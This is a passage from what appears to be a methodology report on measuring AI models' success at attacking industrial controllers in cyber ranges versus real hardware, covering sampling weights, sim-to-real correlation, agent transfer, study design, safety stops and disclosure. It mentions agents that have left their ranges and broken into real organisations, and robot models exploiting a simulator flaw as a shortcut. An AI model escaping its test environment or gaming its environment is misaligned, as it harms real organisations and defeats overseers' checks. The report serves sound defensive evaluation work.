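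Evaluators can also use the weights to decide how many controllers of each class to test. Suppose the range has 90 Linux controllers and ten real-time ones, and the model succeeds against two of the real-time ones. The exact interval for that class is 3% to 56%, and the class makes up 70% of the utility's controllers. With one run per controller, the overall estimate of 38% has a standard error of about 9 points. If the evaluators had tested 30 Linux controllers and 70 real-time ones instead, the standard error would have been 4 points for the same number of runs.

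### How the weighting can go wrong

The formula assumes that a model does equally well against a class in the range and in the plant. This assumption fails if the class stands in for something the evaluators didn't measure. Pearl and Bareinboim give the example of grouping patients by language skill when age is what changes the treatment's effect. If New Yorkers acquire those skills younger than people in the other city do, people with the same skills will differ in age between the two cities and may respond differently to the treatment.

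The class "Linux controller" could mislead in the same way. Suppose the model succeeds on 95% of Linux controllers with old firmware and 20% of those with current firmware. If 80% of the Linux controllers in the range have old firmware, the model's success rate for the class is 80%. If only 20% of the utility's Linux controllers have old firmware, the rate at the utility is 35%, and the overall estimate falls from 38% to about 25%. The evaluators would need to split the class by firmware version.

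They also need to define the classes by features that were fixed before the attack. Dividing controllers by whether they raised an alarm would be a mistake, because the attack itself affects the alarms. The share of controllers in alarm on an ordinary day would differ from the share during an intrusion.

Choosing the classes requires knowing how the attack works. *Effect heterogeneity and variable selection for standardizing causal effects* (2016) describes diagrams that include every cause of the outcome whose distribution differs between the two populations. For a firmware exploit, these causes might include the C library and memory protection, which affected how devices responded to the same flaw in Muench and colleagues' experiment. For an unauthorised stop command, the protocol and the login settings would matter more.

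Finally, the shares have to be accurate. A single utility can take them from its equipment list if the list is up to date and includes firmware versions. National shares are harder to establish. For example, the estimate that CODESYS runs on at least a fifth of the world's PLCs gives no breakdown by version or settings. An evaluator who doesn't know a share can repeat the calculation with a low and a high value and report both results.

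Pearl and Bareinboim observe that researchers would rather list threats to a result than state the assumptions under which it would transfer, because explicit assumptions invite criticism. One example is a range report whose only caveat is that "real environments may differ." It is more useful to state an assumption that somebody can test, such as "We assume that success on each firmware version is the same on physical devices."

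### How well robot simulators have predicted reality

Robotics researchers have tested this kind of assumption for years by running the same control software in a simulator and on a physical robot. Their methods carry over well to cyber ranges, but their results don't provide a conversion factor for them.

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, scanned a laboratory room to build a virtual copy and had nine navigation models cross both. The models made 810 runs, half of them on a physical robot, which took 40.5 hours. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none. Nearly all the models scored close to 100% in the simulator, but their success on the robot varied widely. A cyber range that every new model completes would likewise no longer show which model is better.

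Part of the problem was a flaw in the simulator. Simulated robots slid along walls after hitting them, and some models had learned to use this as a shortcut, but the physical robot stopped on contact. The researchers then tested the simulator with sliding on and off and with different amounts of random movement error. The correlation was highest, at 0.844, with sliding off and no movement error. But they chose these settings using the same nine models, so the correlation would probably be lower for other models.

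*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three simulators with physical tests, using five robot-control models, nine tasks, 11,800 simulated runs and 1,115 physical ones. The simulators' average correlations with the physical results were 0.40, 0.73 and 0.79. One simulator ranked the five models exactly as the physical tests did when the wording of instructions changed, but its ranking had no correlation with the physical one when the lighting and image quality changed. A cyber range could similarly predict real results well for password attacks and poorly for firmware exploits.

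These correlations are imprecise despite the thousands of runs, because each correlation compares only five models. A single correlation of 0.79 from five models has an approximate 95% interval of −0.3 to 0.98. AISI or anyone else validating an industrial range would need results from many more than five AI models to get a useful estimate of the correlation.

Range results can also correlate strongly with hardware results and still be far off. If three models score 90%, 80% and 70% on a range and 50%, 40% and 30% on hardware, the correlation is perfect but the range overstates success by 40 points. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), a study of surgical robots, therefore also reports the mean bias error, which is the average of simulated minus real success. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024) adds a measure of ranking mistakes that gives more weight to swapping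 two models when their real performance is far apart. Correct ranking is what matters for choosing between models, but the bias matters more to a plant owner assessing a risk.

### Moving trained cyber agents between networks

Researchers have also moved cyber agents from one simulated network to another. Most of these agents are small programs trained by reinforcement learning, which means they learn by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. They adapt much less easily than language models, so the performance they lose in the move probably overstates what a language model would lose.

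In *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, Saika, Du and Piplai (2026) trained attack agents in one simulator and ran them in another without retraining. With hand-written rules for translating between the two, an agent won 99.1% of its attempts in the training simulator and 47.4% in the new one. The team then added a learned step that made the two simulators' data look more alike. An agent trained this way won 60.5% in the training simulator and 45.2% in the new one. The agents' scores differed by nearly 39 points in the training simulator but by about two in the new one, so the training simulator scores were a poor guide to how the two agents would compare elsewhere.

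A third simulator represented its network very differently. The agent with only the translation rules won none of its 20 attempts there, while the one with the learned step won all of them. The rules had put the data into the right format, but the same position in the data meant something different in each simulator, and the agent with only the rules did almost nothing.

There is less evidence from emulated networks, which run real operating systems and services. Saika and colleagues compared the types of action their transferred agents used with those used by an agent built for the emulator. The proportions of each type were fairly similar. But the team did not report how often the transferred agents succeeded in the emulator, and an agent can choose the right type of action and still fail because its exploit is for the wrong software version. The team describes direct emulation as an open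 challenge.

*NASimEmu* (2023) tested a simulator-trained agent on an emulated network of ten virtual machines. The agent broke into machines and reached protected parts of the network, although unreliable connections made some of its actions fail. This was a single demonstration, and the paper gives no success rate. *Unified Emulation-Simulation Training Environment for Autonomous Cyber Agents* (Li, 2023) reports full transfer to an emulated network, but the simulator had been generated automatically from that same network. The result is evidence that a simulator can copy one network well, but it is little evidence of how an agent would perform on an unfamiliar network.

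The most careful of these studies, *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026), trained defenders in a simulator and tested them on a range of 37 virtual machines belonging to Sweden's defence research agency. In each of 134 two-hour episodes, an automated attacker tried to spread, and the defender could shut machines down or cut them off. The score counted the damage from the attack and the disruption from shutting down machines that people needed.

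Before each episode, the team randomly chose the attacker's strategy, whether simulated employees were at work, and which of three minor machines to remove. Removing a machine made no significant difference, but the presence of employees made a large one because their normal activity set off false alarms that the defenders reacted to. When the attacker followed a direct route, the best trained defender's costs were 80% higher with employees present. Even without employees, doing nothing against this attacker would have led to lower costs than using any of the automated defenders. The five human defenders handled false alarms best and had the lowest costs overall, though five is a very small sample.

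*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026) also stresses realistic users, since a defender trained without them may learn to stop attacks in ways that disrupt everyone's work. Similarly, an attack range with defenders but no ordinary activity could make an attacking model look easier to catch than it would be at a real utility. An alarm triggered by an AI agent stands out on a silent network, but at a utility it may be one of 200 that morning.

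### Designing a paired study

The best-supported design combines many cheap range runs with fewer runs on matching hardware. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, developed the statistics for robots. The estimate of real performance is

average range score on all devices + average of (hardware score − range score) on the devices tested both ways.

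Suppose a model scores 60% across 200 emulated controllers. Evaluators choose 30 of them at random and buy the physical versions. On those 30, the model scores 62% in emulation and 47% on hardware, so emulation overstates success by 15 points. Subtracting 15 points from the 60% score gives a corrected estimate of 45% for all 200. This method corrects for a biased emulator as long as the 30 are chosen at random. If the evaluators choose the devices that were easiest to emulate, the correction will probably be too small.

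The savings depend on how strongly the paired scores correlate. With 60 pairs, Badithela and colleagues needed over 25% fewer physical trials when the correlation was 0.72, over 20% fewer when it was 0.59, and no fewer when it was about −0.05. Even a good simulator therefore replaced only about a quarter of the physical trials, and an industrial range is unlikely to do much better until somebody measures its correlation with hardware.

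A study of 30 controllers could take three models from each of ten manufacturers. The evaluators should hold back some of the manufacturers while they improve the emulators, so that they don't tune and test on the same cases. Holding back three manufacturers leaves only nine controllers for the final check. With three runs on each, a within-device correlation of 0.6 and a success rate near 40%, the standard error would be about 14 points, so a result of 60% would not clearly show that a forecast of 40% was wrong. The evaluators could instead calculate the correction from nine manufacturers, use it to predict the tenth, and repeat this until each manufacturer has been left out once.

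Evaluators should write down their predictions before anyone connects the agent to the hardware. A useful prediction includes a number and the results that would count against it, such as "45% on the physical controllers, and we will call the cyber range unreliable if the result is below 25% or above 65%". Otherwise almost any result can look like confirmation. Evaluators should also fix the number of runs in advance, because they will overstate the score if they stop as soon as it looks impressive.

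Evaluators looking for the cause of a difference should change only one thing in each comparison. But a factor can matter much more in one setting than in another. In Nyberg and colleagues' study, simulated employees raised the best trained defender's costs by 80% against the direct attacker and by 11% against one that explored more widely. A team that had tested the effect of employees only against the exploring attacker would have concluded that they hardly mattered. Evaluators can vary several factors at random in software, where runs take few resources, and keep the one-change comparisons for hardware.

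Some hardware runs should include people defending the network while working normal shifts and handling ordinary alarms. Each team counts as one observation of how defenders behave, however many attacks it faces, so four teams facing five attacks each are more informative than one team facing twenty.

Evaluators also have to set safety stopping rules before the first run. On a laboratory waterworks, a hard-wired cut-off that the agent cannot reach should stop the pump while the water is well below the tank's rim. A person should end the run if the agent contacts anything outside the test network or tries to overwrite a controller's permanent storage when no spare controller is available. Scoring every stopped run as a failure could understate the model's success rate. If 9 of 20 runs succeed and staff stop 3 others, evaluators should report that the success rate would have been between 45%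 and 60% without the stops.

### Cost, secrecy and live plants

The number of runs per device depends partly on cost. If C is the cost of obtaining and preparing a device and c the cost of one run, the most informative number of runs per device for a given budget is about

√((C / c) × (1 − ρ) / ρ).

Suppose a controller costs $2,000 to buy and set up, a run costs $168 and the within-device correlation is 0.6. The formula gives 2.8, or about three runs per controller. With three runs each, 29 controllers cost about $73,000 and are worth 40 independent observations. With ten runs each, the same money pays for 19 controllers, which are worth 30. Staff time would add a lot to the cost of both designs, especially if the tank takes hours to fill. Nyberg and colleagues' 134 episodes took 268 hours of range time, not counting the half hour that the network needed to settle each time.

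A table showing which controllers an AI model can take over would help attackers, and manufacturers need time to fix the flaws. Evaluators can therefore publish results under code names such as "family A" and give the real names to the manufacturers and a national cybersecurity agency. They can also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of their predictions, which keeps the predictions hidden but lets others check later that nobody changed the file. Nyberg and colleagues could not share their range or the attack tool, but they published the logs of every episode in their evaluation, so others can at least check the analysis. Keeping the held-back devices secret also prevents AI developers from training a model on them.

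None of this justifies running an attacking agent on a working plant. Saika and colleagues call live evaluation costly and unsafe even for ordinary networks, and agents have already left their ranges and broken into real organisations. A plant could instead lend spare controllers with their actual firmware and settings, or allow tests on equipment it is about to scrap. Testing during a planned shutdown is still risky, because an agent could leave behind a changed setting that causes trouble only after the restart. Owners who allow such a test should disconnect the equipment from the rest of the plant, then reload and check every controller before using it again.

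### What a report should disclose

Readers can judge a transfer claim only if they know what the evaluators sampled and what they assumed. A report on an industrial range should include:

- the exact claim, and the devices or plants it is meant to cover
- the model and checkpoint, its scaffold, its safeguards, the token budget, the starting point and any hints
- the numbers of runs, devices, manufacturers and sites, each given separately
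- how the evaluators chose the devices, and which ones they dropped because the emulator didn't work
- the successes on each device, with an interval that allows for repeated runs
- how many runs reached each step and how many got past it
- which parts of each emulated device the builders replaced, and how its behaviour compared with the physical device
- the share of the installed base in each device class, where that figure comes from, and the lowest and highest possible result if a class went untested
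- the predictions, the date on which the evaluators recorded them, and anything they changed afterwards
- the defenders and ordinary users present, the time of the first alarm, and every action that a person approved or refused
- the runs that the evaluators stopped or excluded, and any equipment that the agent damaged
- who paid for the study, what the evaluators sell, and what they left out for security reasons
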